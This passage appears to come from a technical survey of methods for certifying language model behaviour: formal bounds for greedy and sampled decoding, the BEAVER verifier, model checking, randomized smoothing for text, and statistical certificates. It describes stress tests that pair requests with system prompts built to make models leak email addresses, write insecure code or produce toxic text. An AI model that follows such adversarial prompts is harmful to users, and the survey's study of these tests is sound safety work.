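The proofs for T steps combine without loss, but all of them have to succeed, so whether the whole answer can be certified depends on the step with the weakest bound. If a verifier could certify 95% of steps and failures were independent, it would certify about 60% of ten-token answers and 0.6% of 100-token answers.

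*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) applies the same induction to a single prompt that a server processes in two contexts, such as batches of different shapes. In its experiment, changing the batch shape at reduced precision altered all three tested generations within the first several steps, but at full precision it altered none within the measured length.

Some systems choose among fixed candidate answers instead of generating text freely. They add up the log-probabilities of each candidate's tokens and pick the highest total. For these systems, the required margin grows with answer length. If each candidate has L tokens and each token can shift its total by at most ε, the leading candidate's total can fall by Lε while its rival's rises by Lε. The lead must therefore exceed 2Lε, compared with 2ε for single-token answers.

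### When one margin fails

If another token z scores highest at step t for some prompts in S(x), the answers branch. For those prompts, the model continues from y₁…y_{t−1}z, so the certificates for later steps, which cover only continuations of y₁…y_t, don't apply. The two branches may still end in the same answer. Suppose the question about 2^100 and 10^30 no longer asks for a letter only, and the model replies "The answer is A" to some wordings and "A is larger" to others. The texts differ from the first token, but both parse to A.

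A verifier can handle this by building a tree of possible answers. At each step, it keeps every token that, according to its bounds, could score highest for some prompt in S(x), and continues from each one until the answer ends. Every prompt's actual answer is then a path in the tree. If all the paths parse to A, the verifier has certified the parsed answer, though not the exact text.

The tree can grow quickly, since two possible winners at each of 20 steps give about a million texts. Loose bounds also add branches that no real prompt would produce. The verifier could prune some of these by constraining the inputs to those for which z won, much as β-CROWN adds a ReLU unit's state as a constraint after a split.

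Tests of exact text can also overstate consistency compared with a certificate, which requires the response to survive every edit. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini with greedy decoding on 20 prompts, each with five small edits, and measured the share of edits that left the whole response unchanged. As the paper notes, this share is never lower than the share of prompts whose response survives all five edits. If exactly one of the five edits to each prompt changed the response, the first share would be 80% and the second zero.

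### Sampled answers

Most chatbots pick tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so a prompt produces a distribution over answers. The natural measure of the difference between two such distributions, p and q, is their total variation distance, which is half the sum of |p(a) − q(a)| over all answers a. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same event, such as "the reply is A".

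Suppose that, after any given sequence of generated tokens, switching from x to x′ moves the distribution of the next token by at most d. The distribution of T-token answers then moves by at most

1 − (1 − d)^T.

This is because the two answers can be generated side by side. If two distributions are d apart, we can sample from them jointly so that the results agree with probability 1 − d. As long as the answers have agreed so far, their next tokens agree with probability at least 1 − d, so all T tokens agree with probability at least (1 − d)^T. The probability of any event under one answer distribution differs from its probability under the other by at most the probability that the two answers differ.

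For d = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is about 0.63. Keeping it below 0.05 at this length requires d to be about 0.0005. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. If x always produces the same token and x′ produces a different one 1% of the time at every step, the distance after 100 tokens equals the bound.

A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence can give a tighter bound for long answers, because divergences add up over steps. If the divergence is at most 0.0002 per step, Pinsker's inequality limits d to 0.01. Over 100 steps the total divergence is at most 0.02, so the same inequality limits the distance for the whole answer to 0.1. The worst case in the previous paragraph can't occur under this limit, since its divergence is about 0.01 per step, 50 times what is allowed.

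Verification shouldn't require sampled answers to have identical text, because the text varies even when the prompt doesn't change. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the most probable text has a probability of about 0.00003, and two answers to the same prompt are identical in fewer than one in 100 million pairs. Answers with different wording may still agree on everything a user cares about.

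Similarity of the whole text isn't a good substitute, because a response can stay similar overall while changing a critical name, relation or conclusion, as *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) points out. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) deals with the same problem for changes to a model's training data. It calls a generation stable if an attacker cannot change any of its tokens, and valid if an attacker cannot push it into a predefined harmful set. Stability rules out a change from "2.2g" to "2.3g", but it also rules out harmless changes, such as replacing the opening word "You" with a suitable alternative.

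A more useful quantity is the probability that a sampled answer has a given feature, such as parsing to A. This probability is a sum over all possible answers, and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens with a limit of 32 tokens per answer allows more than 10^165 answers.

### How BEAVER bounds a probability

*BEAVER* introduces a verifier of the same name that bounds this sum without listing every answer. The verifier takes a model, one prompt and a check Φ, which is any deterministic program that tests whether a complete response satisfies a requirement. It computes lower and upper bounds on P, the total probability of all responses that satisfy Φ.

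BEAVER records its search in a tree called a token trie. The root is the empty response, and each edge adds one token and is labeled with the model's probability for that token. The probability of reaching a node is the product of the probabilities on the path to it from the root. One run of the model, or forward pass, on a partial response gives the probability of every possible next token, and BEAVER adds a child node for each.

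The leaves of this tree make up the frontier. Some are complete responses that satisfy Φ and some are complete responses that violate it. The rest are unresolved, because they are incomplete or BEAVER hasn't checked them yet. The bounds are

lower bound = total probability of the satisfying leaves,

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the violating leaves.

Every possible response is either a leaf or a continuation of exactly one unresolved leaf, so the leaf probabilities always sum to 1. The lower bound is the total probability of the responses already found to satisfy Φ. The upper bound adds the unresolved probability, all of which could still satisfy Φ. Expanding a leaf divides its probability among its children and leaves both bounds unchanged. Checking a complete response either raises the lower bound or reduces the upper one. A user can stop at any time and still have a sound interval.

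At each step, BEAVER selects the most probable unresolved leaf. If the leaf is complete, BEAVER runs Φ on it; otherwise, BEAVER expands it with a forward pass. The search stops when every unresolved leaf has a probability of at most ε, a preset tolerance.

The paper illustrates this with a toy model that is asked to list all files and answers with a command. A response violates Φ if it contains "rm", "chmod" or "/etc/passwd", and ε is 0.08. The table shows each selection.

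| Selected leaf | Probability | Action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty response | 1.00 | expand | 0 | 1 |
| ls | 0.60 | expand | 0 | 1 |
| ls -la | 0.36 | expand | 0 | 1 |
| ls -la, complete | 0.30 | satisfies | 0.30 | 1 |
| ls, complete | 0.18 | satisfies | 0.48 | 1 |
| echo | 0.15 | expand | 0.48 | 1 |
| rm | 0.12 | expand | 0.48 | 1 |
| echo ~ | 0.10 | expand | 0.48 | 1 |
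| rm -rf | 0.10 | expand | 0.48 | 1 |
| echo ~, complete | 0.10 | satisfies | 0.58 | 1 |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | expand | 0.58 | 1 |
| rm -rf /home, complete | 0.09 | violates | 0.58 | 0.91 |

After eight forward passes, P lies between 0.58 and 0.91. In this example, a response that contains "rm" violates Φ regardless of what follows. If BEAVER rejected such responses as soon as "rm" appeared, it would need only five passes, and the upper bound would fall to 0.83.

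### Why the most probable branch comes first

*BEAVER* proves that this selection rule reaches any tolerance ε in the fewest possible forward passes, among verifiers that start from an empty tree and expand one partial response per pass. Any such verifier must expand every partial response with a probability above ε, and BEAVER expands only those. A partial response is never more probable than its beginning, so the search expands partial responses in order of decreasing probability and stops before expanding one at or below ε.

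The number of passes is also limited, because fewer than 1/ε partial responses of any one length can have a probability above ε. With ε = 0.001 and a limit of 32 tokens, the search needs fewer than 32,000 passes.

The theorem is about the most probable unresolved leaf, so it doesn't guarantee the narrowest interval for a given number of passes. Suppose the first pass gives two leaves, one with a probability of 0.6 that continues in thousands of ways and one with a probability of 0.4 that always ends at the next token. BEAVER uses its second pass on the first leaf and resolves nothing, while choosing the other leaf would resolve 0.4. In the paper's tests, two alternative rules certified a few more insecure-code prompts as safe than BEAVER did, but used 30 to 40% more passes.

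### Tests on five models

*BEAVER* reports tests on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. BEAVER uses only the model's output probabilities, so it needs no bounds on attention or normalisation. For the same reason, it can handle expert routing, which one of the five models uses.

Each of the three tasks had 300 prompts, which combined an ordinary request with a system prompt designed to make the model misbehave. The privacy task tested whether the model would output one of 3,294 real email addresses within 16 tokens. The insecure code and toxicity tasks allowed up to 32 tokens and used existing detectors as Φ. BEAVER certified a prompt as risky if the upper bound on P was below 0.9, meaning that responses that violate Φ have a total probability above 10%. It certified a prompt as safe if the lower bound was at least 0.9, and left it undecided otherwise.

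| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

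The baseline verifier samples complete responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. Its bounds are also sound, but each sample requires generating a full response, and repeats don't tighten the bounds. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the baseline across the five models, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On insecure code, it certified 1.2 times as many with about two thirds of the passes. On privacy, the two methods gave almost the same results because a few addresses account for most of the probability, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes.

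With 32 prompts running at once, verifying each prompt took about two minutes for insecure code and toxicity, and 3.5 seconds for privacy. A whole task of 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or on two for the largest model.

### Where the bounds stay wide

BEAVER left 6% of the privacy prompts open, compared with 21% for toxicity and 46% for insecure code. A smaller tolerance ε leaves fewer prompts open but requires many more passes. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the number of open prompts from 176 to 99 and raised the average number of passes from about 220 to 6,100.

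Long and varied answers are harder still. Suppose a model has two equally likely tokens at every step. After ten steps, there are 1,024 possible partial responses, each with a probability just below 0.001. With ε = 0.001, BEAVER would stop there before completing any response, and the interval would still be [0, 1].

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. These chains are too long to enumerate, so *BEAVER* sampled 50 for each prompt and bounded only the answer that follows each chain. In 301 of the chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request. BEAVER could certify the answer as safe for only one of them, because the model can phrase a refusal in many ways and most phrasings have a probability below ε.

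In the same tests, nine of ten code prompts for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were risky after some chains and safe after others. We can therefore infer little from a bound on the final answer after one chain about the answer after another, even for the same prompt.

BEAVER also needs access to next-token probabilities, so outside researchers can't use it on most models behind an API. The reported results apply to sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and to the stated length limits. BEAVER drops unlikely tokens to save time but counts their probability as unresolved, so the bounds stay sound. Rounding is a more serious problem. The paper mentions that the probabilities returned by the server vary somewhat between runs, so each run's bounds are exact only for the probabilities returned in that run.

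### From one prompt to several

Each BEAVER interval applies to one fixed prompt, not to any rewording of it. To compare a finite list of prompts, a user could run BEAVER on each and compare the intervals. The paper reports no such experiment, but the comparison follows directly from its bounds.

Suppose the probability of replying A lies in [0.70, 0.80] for the original prompt and in [0.75, 0.90] for a rewording. They can differ by at most 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. If the second interval were [0.85, 0.95], the intervals wouldn't overlap and the probabilities would differ by at least 0.05, which would prove that the model isn't perfectly consistent. For a longer list of prompts, the probabilities for any two can differ by at most the largest upper bound minus the smallest lower bound.

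Two prompts can have the same answer probabilities and still get different answers. If each prompt produces A 75% of the time, independent replies to them are both A only 56% of the time. If each prompt is guaranteed to produce A at least 99% of the time, independent replies are both A at least 98% of the time.

This approach could cover the 50 layouts discussed earlier, and single-letter replies should take far fewer passes than code does. It can't cover large synonym sets, because 3.5 billion prompts would take about 500 years at the batched rate for insecure code or toxicity.

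To cover such a set without listing its prompts, a verifier would need bounds on each next-token probability that hold for every prompt in S(x). If every prompt gives each token of a three-token reply a probability of at least 0.95, the whole reply has a probability of at least 0.857. The tree search could then use the lower bounds instead of exact probabilities. However, each node would need its own certificate over S(x), so this approach faces the same obstacle as greedy decoding.

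*BEAVER* also combines its single-prompt results into statistical certificates, which are confidence intervals for the share of risky prompts in the distributions behind the three tasks. For every model, at least 42% of privacy prompts were risky, with 95% confidence. The introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but the paper's tables support it only for privacy. The lower limits are 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxicity.

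These intervals are useful for proving risk but not safety. Open prompts count as not risky, so the true share of risky prompts could be above an interval's upper end. The sampling was also avoidable, since the three distributions contain only 4,096 to 10,000 prompts each. At the reported average speeds, BEAVER could check every prompt in any one of them in at most about six hours per model, which would remove the sampling error.

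### Three related methods

Three other methods prove claims about generated text or the decisions based on it. Gross and colleagues check properties of likely continuations with a tool called LLMCHECKER. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) verifies models that choose actions in a simulated environment. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes a lower bound on the probability that a model produces a harmful response.

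| Method | What it computes | What it covers | Models tested | Longest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | lower and upper bounds on a property's probability | one prompt | five models, 4–70 billion parameters | 32 tokens |
| LLMCHECKER | exact probability in a truncated version of generation | one prompt | BERT and five models of 2–7 billion parameters | 10 tokens |
| Verification of decisions | exact probability of failure in a task | every state the model can reach, described with one template | five models, 1.5–7 billion parameters | one action per prompt |
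| Nazeri and colleagues | lower bound on the probability of harm | one prompt | Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Phi-4 | 128 tokens |

### Model checking of likely continuations

LLMCHECKER turns generation into a Markov chain, a network of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Each state is the text so far. From each state, the tool keeps the most probable next tokens until it has k of them or their total probability reaches a threshold α. It assigns the remaining probability to a dead-end state. Storm, a standard model checker, then evaluates statements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express quantities such as the probability that the text eventually contains a male term.

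Gross and colleagues tested continuations of "The player won because" up to five tokens long, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. For Mistral-7B, the probability of a male term was 3.65%, compared with 0.30% for a female term. The chain for the male-term check had about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. Gemma-7B's chain had 94 states and took seconds, but the model produced no useful continuation.

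These probabilities are exact for the truncated chain but not for the model. If each step keeps only 80% of the probability, 67% has gone to the dead end after five steps. Mistral's true probability of producing a male term could therefore be far higher than 3.65%, and a result of zero wouldn't prove that the model never produces one. BEAVER handles this problem by including the unexplored probability in its upper bound. In a separate comparison with two-token continuations, raising the limit from nine tokens per step to 32,000 changed Gemma-2B's result only from 0.4% to 0.5%, so the omitted text doesn't always matter much.

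LLMCHECKER's synonym test compares a finite list of prompts. It replaced "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" and "jock", and computed the probability of a male term within three tokens. "Athlete" and "champ" led to clearly higher probabilities than "contestant" and "jock". With α = 0.95, up to 14% of the probability can go unexplored over three steps, and more if a step reaches the limit of nine tokens before it reaches α. Differences between two synonyms that are smaller than the unexplored probability are therefore proven only for the truncated chains.

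### Verifying a model's decisions

In the second paper by Gross and colleagues, only the action named in the generated text matters. At each step, a program inserts the current state of a task into a fixed template, the model replies, and a parser extracts an action. The policy is memoryless, meaning each prompt describes only the current state. With fixed random seeds, the same prompt always produces the same reply.

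The verifier starts at the initial state, queries the model for an action, adds every state that the action can lead to, and repeats until it finds no new states. Storm then computes the exact probability of failure. The length of the reply is not an obstacle because the verifier runs the model on every prompt that can arise. This proof by enumeration works because the tasks are small.

In one task, the model must cross a 4 × 4 grid of ice, where it often slips sideways, and reach a goal without falling into a hole. Four of the five models fall in with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a small network trained on the task. Mistral-7B never falls in, but it can reach only four states. Any route from start to goal includes at least seven, so Mistral can never reach the goal either.

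Other tasks were slower. Checking Llama 3.2 3B on a simple stock-trading task took 11 minutes for 691 states and gave a 15% probability of bankruptcy. Checking a small reasoning model on the same task hit the five-hour limit.

Because the template never changes, these proofs don't cover reworded instructions. A verifier could cover a list of wordings by querying the model with each one at every state and computing the worst case over all choices. This would multiply the number of queries by at least the number of wordings. That is feasible for tasks of this size, but the paper doesn't test it.

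### One-sided bounds

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree as BEAVER, but look only for harmful responses. They assume that a harmful response stays harmful whatever the model adds, so the search can stop extending a prefix once it is harmful and count its whole probability. The sum over the prefixes found is a lower bound on the probability of harm, because harmful responses the search missed could only increase the total.

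To find harmful branches quickly, the search favours probable branches whose internal vectors point in a direction that indicates harm. This direction is the difference between the model's average internal vectors for 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses. If the direction is a poor guide, the bound will be lower but still valid.

The search can reveal behaviour too rare for sampling to find. For the prompt "What are the best ways to rob a bank?", sampling about 1,000 tokens from Llama 3.2 3B found no harmful response, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the probability of one ran from zero to roughly 0.1. With the same number of tokens, the search gave a proven lower bound of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, depending on the sampling settings.

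*BEAVER* compares its method with its own implementation of this one-sided method. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 18 of 50 code prompts as risky, and the one-sided method certified 13. On toxicity, the figures were 47 and 20. The one-sided method certified no prompt as safe, because a lower bound on harm can't rule out more harm.

However, two lower bounds are enough to prove inconsistency when the answers exclude each other. Suppose a search shows that the model's reply begins with option A at least 60% of the time for the original prompt, and with option B at least 60% of the time for a reworded prompt. The reworded prompt can then produce A at most 40% of the time, so the probabilities of A differ by at least 20 percentage points.

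## What can random sampling guarantee when bounds are too loose?

Sampling methods only run the model and read its answers, whereas bound-based verifiers have to track a set of prompts through every attention block, and BEAVER needs the model's next-token probabilities. Sampling therefore works the same way for an encoder, a decoder with expert routing and a closed model behind an API, so it transfers to language models more easily than any other approach. However, sampling methods prove less about the original model. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for every input in a perturbation set, but the guarantee applies to a smoothed version of the model. Statistical certificates do apply to the original model, but they only limit how often it fails on prompts drawn from a stated distribution.

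### How smoothing produces a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result, for image classifiers. Let f be any classifier, and let g(x) be the class that f outputs most often when Gaussian noise is added to x. The noise adds to each entry of x an independent normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Suppose f outputs A on a share p_A of the noisy copies, and no other class has a share above p_B. Then g outputs A at every point within a Euclidean distance

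R = (s/2)(F(p_A) − F(p_B))

of x. Here G(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and F is the inverse of G.

The proof asks how badly the vote can change when the input moves from x to x + δ:

1. The cloud of noisy copies moves by δ, while the region where f outputs A stays where it is. All we know about that region is that it held a share p_A of the old cloud.
2. A's share falls most if the region is everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, so that the cloud moves straight across the boundary and out of the region. This follows from an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests.
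3. Measured along δ, that boundary is s·F(p_A) from x and s·F(p_A) − |δ| from the new centre. A's share is therefore still at least G(F(p_A) − |δ|/s).
4. By the same reasoning, a rival's share is at most G(F(p_B) + |δ|/s).
5. A stays ahead as long as F(p_A) − |δ|/s is greater than F(p_B) + |δ|/s, which rearranges to |δ| < R.

With s = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the values of F are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

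The proof assumes nothing about f, which can even be random, so it also covers a language model that samples its words. Cohen and colleagues showed that the radius can't be improved without more information about f, because for any longer move, some classifier has the same vote shares at x and a different majority at the new point.

Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, and set p_B to 1 − p_A. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. With more copies, the bound is usually tighter and the radius larger. If 900 out of 1,000 copies vote for A, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.87 and the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.56. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 1.2 with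 1,000 copies and 1.9 with 100,000.

On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the best smoothed network for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% were correct with a certificate. For a radius of 3.0, which required four times as much noise, the figures were 44% and 12%. Each certificate took 110 seconds.

### The certificate belongs to the smoothed model

Suppose a language model f answers B to the question about 2^100 and 10^30 as written, but A to most randomly altered versions. The smoothed model g, which returns f's most common answer across those versions, answers A, and a certificate can prove that g still answers A when the prompt changes a little. But f still answers B to the original prompt, so the guarantee is useful only if the developer deploys g, which means running f many times for every answer.

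Prediction needs fewer runs than certification because it only has to identify the winner of the vote. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies of each image and on 1% with 10,000. They also point out that an attacker can force the procedure to abstain by making a small change that brings the vote close to a tie, even if the change is within the certified radius.

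The smoothed model is also only as accurate as f is on noisy inputs. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images, but someone who uses a language model through an API can't do that or add Gaussian noise to the embeddings. A ball of embeddings also describes rewording poorly. Smoothing methods for text therefore randomise the words.

### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (2020), by Ye, Gong and Liu, replaces each word with a random choice from its synonym list, which includes the word itself, and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) notes that this works with any model, including models that split words into pieces, which interval bounds for word substitution did not handle.

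The guarantee depends on how much the synonym lists overlap. Suppose each list has ten words, and the lists for "larger" and "bigger" share nine of them. If an attacker swaps one word for the other, we can pair up the random choices at that position so that they agree 90% of the time. After r substitutions of this kind, the altered copies of the two prompts agree with probability 0.9^r, so A's share can fall by at most 1 − 0.9^r. If A starts with 95% of the vote, it has at least 54% after any five such substitutions and keeps its majority. After six, the lower bound is 48%, so the certificate fails.

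For the guarantee to cover all 3.5 billion versions of a ten-word prompt with nine options per word, the lists of any two interchangeable words would have to share more than about 94% of their entries. Including synonyms of synonyms makes the lists overlap more, but meaning drifts along such chains, as Jia and colleagues found when they connected "good" to "terrible". The random copies would then often mean something different from the original prompt.

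### Hiding and deleting words

Random masking replaces most words with a blank and lets f classify what remains. If all the changed words are hidden, the two masked prompts are identical and f treats them alike. Suppose a prompt has n words, of which k stay visible, and an attacker changes d of them. The chance that every changed word is hidden is

C(n − d, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. With 20 words and two visible, this is 90% for one changed word and 55% for five. If A has 95% of the vote, its share stays just above 50% after any five changes. *RobustMask* (2025) uses the same idea to protect models that rank documents.

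Heavier masking gives stronger guarantees but lowers accuracy. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK, a masking method by Zeng and colleagues, classified AG News articles with 96.2% accuracy when 40% of the words were masked and 91.1% when 90% were masked. At 90% masking, the method certified at least half of the articles against any five changed words. The table also gives a certified radius of one word at 40% masking, which can't follow from the argument above because one changed word would be visible in 60% of the copies, enough to decide the majority vote.

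Deletion works like masking but also covers changes in length. Suppose each token disappears independently with probability q, and someone inserts r new tokens. All the new tokens disappear with probability q^r, leaving a random part of the original prompt, so A's share is at least q^r·p_A. If someone removes r tokens, A's share is at least 1 − (1 − p_A)/q^r, and if they replace r tokens, it is at least p_A − 1 + q^r. With q = 0.9 and p_A = 0.98, A keeps its majority after any six insertions, any six replacements or any 30 removals.

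*AdaptDel* raises the deletion rate with the length of the text, so that long texts keep roughly the same number of tokens. This makes the certificate harder to compute, because an insertion changes the deletion rate for the whole text. The experiments smoothed RoBERTa, an encoder transformer, on sentiment, spam and unreliable-news tasks, with 1,000 copies for each prediction and 4,000 for each certificate. Compared with earlier smoothing methods, the average certified radius was more than 50% larger and accuracy on unchanged text was 0 to 2 percentage points lower. Those earlier methods had already given up some accuracy for robustness, so the total loss from smoothing is larger.

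All of these tasks have redundant inputs. A spam email or a film review usually contains many words that point to the same label, so a classifier can do well with a fraction of them. But if 90% of the words in the question about 2^100 and 10^30 were hidden or deleted, the model would rarely see both numbers. A certificate for arbitrary word changes would also have the same problem as a box that is too wide, because it would have to cover replacing "larger" with "smaller", which changes the correct answer.

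### Smoothing large language models

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) smoothed GPT-3.5 using only calls to its API. Their method first uses a language model to reduce the input to its most informative words. It then makes 1,000 copies, each with synonyms substituted at random positions, and groups the copies by meaning. It keeps only the largest group and takes the vote among those copies.

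The table shows the average number of changed words each method reported as certified on 2,000 examples per dataset. GSM8K is the set of arithmetic word problems. SelfDenoise uses a language model to fill in masked words. Both alternatives used the same word-stripping step.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
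| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, mainly because it looks up synonyms instead of generating them. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on a different model, the open-weight Vicuna. It classified 91.0% of unchanged SST-2 sentences correctly with CluCERT and 84.2% with RanMASK. The comparison doesn't include Vicuna without smoothing, so how much accuracy smoothing loses is unknown. TextBugger, an automated attack that can change more words than the certificates cover, still succeeded on 41.3% of SST-2 sentences.

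CluCERT's radii aren't proven guarantees, because its proof doesn't match the procedure. The proof assumes that once a word is masked, its replacement doesn't depend on what the word was. But a program can't look up a synonym without knowing the original word, so two prompts that differ in a masked word can still produce different copies. The bound on how far the vote can move also includes a stability factor between 0 and 1, which the algorithm takes as an input rather than deriving it. A factor below 1 enlarges every radius, and the certificate is valid only if that factor is correct.

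The filtering step causes another problem because the bound applies to the vote among all random copies, but CluCERT applies it to the largest group, which may differ when the prompt changes. The certificate also covers the stripped-down text instead of the prompt the user typed. One edit to the full prompt could change which words are kept, and so change several words in the text the model sees. The radii are therefore better read as estimates of robustness than as guarantees.

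*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes other uses of smoothing with language models. One method from 2023 deletes tokens from a prompt before a detector checks it for harmful content. It can certify against very long added suffixes, and its certified accuracy depends mainly on how well the detector works on the original text. Another method randomly alters characters but gives no certificate for individual prompts.

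### What counts as a vote when the output is text

A majority vote needs a fixed set of categories. For a single-letter reply, the categories are the letters. For arithmetic, a parser can extract the final number from each response. The parser becomes part of f, so the proof applies to the model and parser together. The proof holds even though there are infinitely many possible numbers, because every other number's share is at most 1 − p_A.

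For open-ended responses, the categories can come from a yes-or-no check on the whole text, like the check Φ in BEAVER. A certificate could then show that a majority of responses would still pass the check after any permitted change to the prompt. The certificate doesn't determine which text the user receives. If the system chooses at random from all the sampled responses, it may return one that failed the check, so it should choose from those in the majority.

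Voting on exact text fails for long answers, because nearly every response is different and gets one vote. Grouping responses by meaning would help, but the grouping rule has to be fixed in advance, because the proof assumes that the same f applies to the original prompt and the changed one. An algorithm that forms the groups from the sampled responses may form different groups for each prompt.

The system can also vote on each token. At every step, it runs the model on many altered copies of the prompt, each followed by the tokens chosen so far, and appends the most common next token. The induction for greedy decoding then applies to the smoothed model, and the certified radius for the whole answer is the smallest radius at any step. With 1,000 copies per step, a 100-token answer takes 100,000 forward passes. The error probabilities also add up, so if each of 100 certificates has a 0.1%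 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%.

### Estimating the failure rate instead

If a developer wants to keep the original model, they can estimate how often rewording changes its answers. The procedure is simple:

1. Define a distribution over prompts. For example, choose a question at random from a fixed set, then have a specified program reword it.
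2. Decide what counts as a failure, such as a parsed answer that differs from the answer to the original wording.
3. Draw n prompts independently and count the failures, k.
4. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the true failure rate.

The one-sided 95% upper limit from Clopper and Pearson's method is the rate u at which k or fewer failures in n draws would have a probability of exactly 5%. With no failures, this means

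(1 − u)^n = 0.05.

With no failures in 300 draws, the upper bound u on the failure rate is about 1%. Three failures in 300 would raise it to about 2.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws without a failure. The calculation is exact for any number of draws and doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of possible prompts.

Most of the difficulty is in the first and third steps. Three rewordings each of 100 questions aren't 300 independent draws, because rewordings of a fragile question tend to fail together. If a language model writes the rewordings, the certificate covers the phrasings that model tends to produce, which may differ from those of real users. The developer also has to choose n in advance, because sampling until the interval looks good invalidates the claim of 95% confidence.

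Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) developed statistical certificates for bias and knowledge comprehension in language models. For bias, a failure could be a response that gets worse when the prompt names a different social group, and for comprehension, it could be a wrong answer to a question about a supplied text. *BEAVER* objects that estimates from samples are based on only a few of a model's possible responses. With one sampled response per prompt, a 1% failure rate could mean that 1% of prompts always fail or that every prompt fails 1% of the time. *BEAVER*'s own certificates over prompts avoid this ambiguity by bounding the response probabilities for each sampled prompt.

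These certificates do not bound the failure rate when an adversary chooses the prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of passing a 300-draw test with no failures. An attacker sampling from the same distribution would need about 200 attempts on average to find a failing prompt, and one who searched deliberately could need far fewer. Adding known attacks to the distribution helps only against attacks that resemble them. Smoothing is stronger here because a valid certificate for g covers every prompt in the set, however the attacker finds it.

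### Random changes with a systematic effect

One might expect random, harmless changes to a prompt to push a model's internal values up about as often as down. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, found that they often don't. Let M be one output of some part of the model, x the original input and δ a random change. The average shift is

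E[M(x + δ) − M(x)],

where E is the average over random changes. For Llama-3.1-8B on one task, Zhou and colleagues measured this for all 4,096 entries of the vector before the logits, and for many of them it was far from zero. They call it perturbation-induced bias.

This shift limits what any certificate for random changes can prove. Suppose that layout changes lower the margin of the right answer by 1 on average, with a variance of 0.04. Chebyshev's inequality implies that for at least a fraction 1 − φ of the changes, the drop is within √(0.04/φ) of the average. For φ = 0.1 this is 0.63, so at least 90% of changes lower the margin by at most 1.63, and a prompt with a margin of 1.2 can't be certified. Correcting the model by adding 1 to the margin would lower this bound to 0.63, and the prompt could be certified. Reducing the variance alone can't bring the bound below 1.

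Zhou and colleagues tried two corrections. One subtracts a constant from a logit. The other uses a linear regression on the model's final vector to predict the shift, and it adds almost no running time because it can be merged into the last matrix. Only the constant needs labelled answers, because they chose it partly by how much it improved accuracy on training examples. Both corrections need access to the model's weights.

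The experiments used base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen-3-8B on classification tasks where the first token gives the answer. Format changes altered separators and numbering, while text changes added typos, markup and invisible characters. The experiments included only tasks where these changes lowered accuracy by more than 1%, so the results probably overstate the damage on ordinary tasks.

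With format changes, the linear correction recovered on average 93% of Qwen's lost accuracy, 68% of Olmo's and 20% of Llama's. It also lowered accuracy on unchanged prompts, by 3 to 5% when correcting for format changes and by up to 16% when correcting for text changes. This is expected because the correction compensates for a shift that unchanged prompts don't have.

The next table gives the average share of examples certified with φ = 0.1, meaning that at least 90% of random changes should leave the answer correct. The Chebyshev version uses the variance of the shifts, and the Hoeffding version uses their range.

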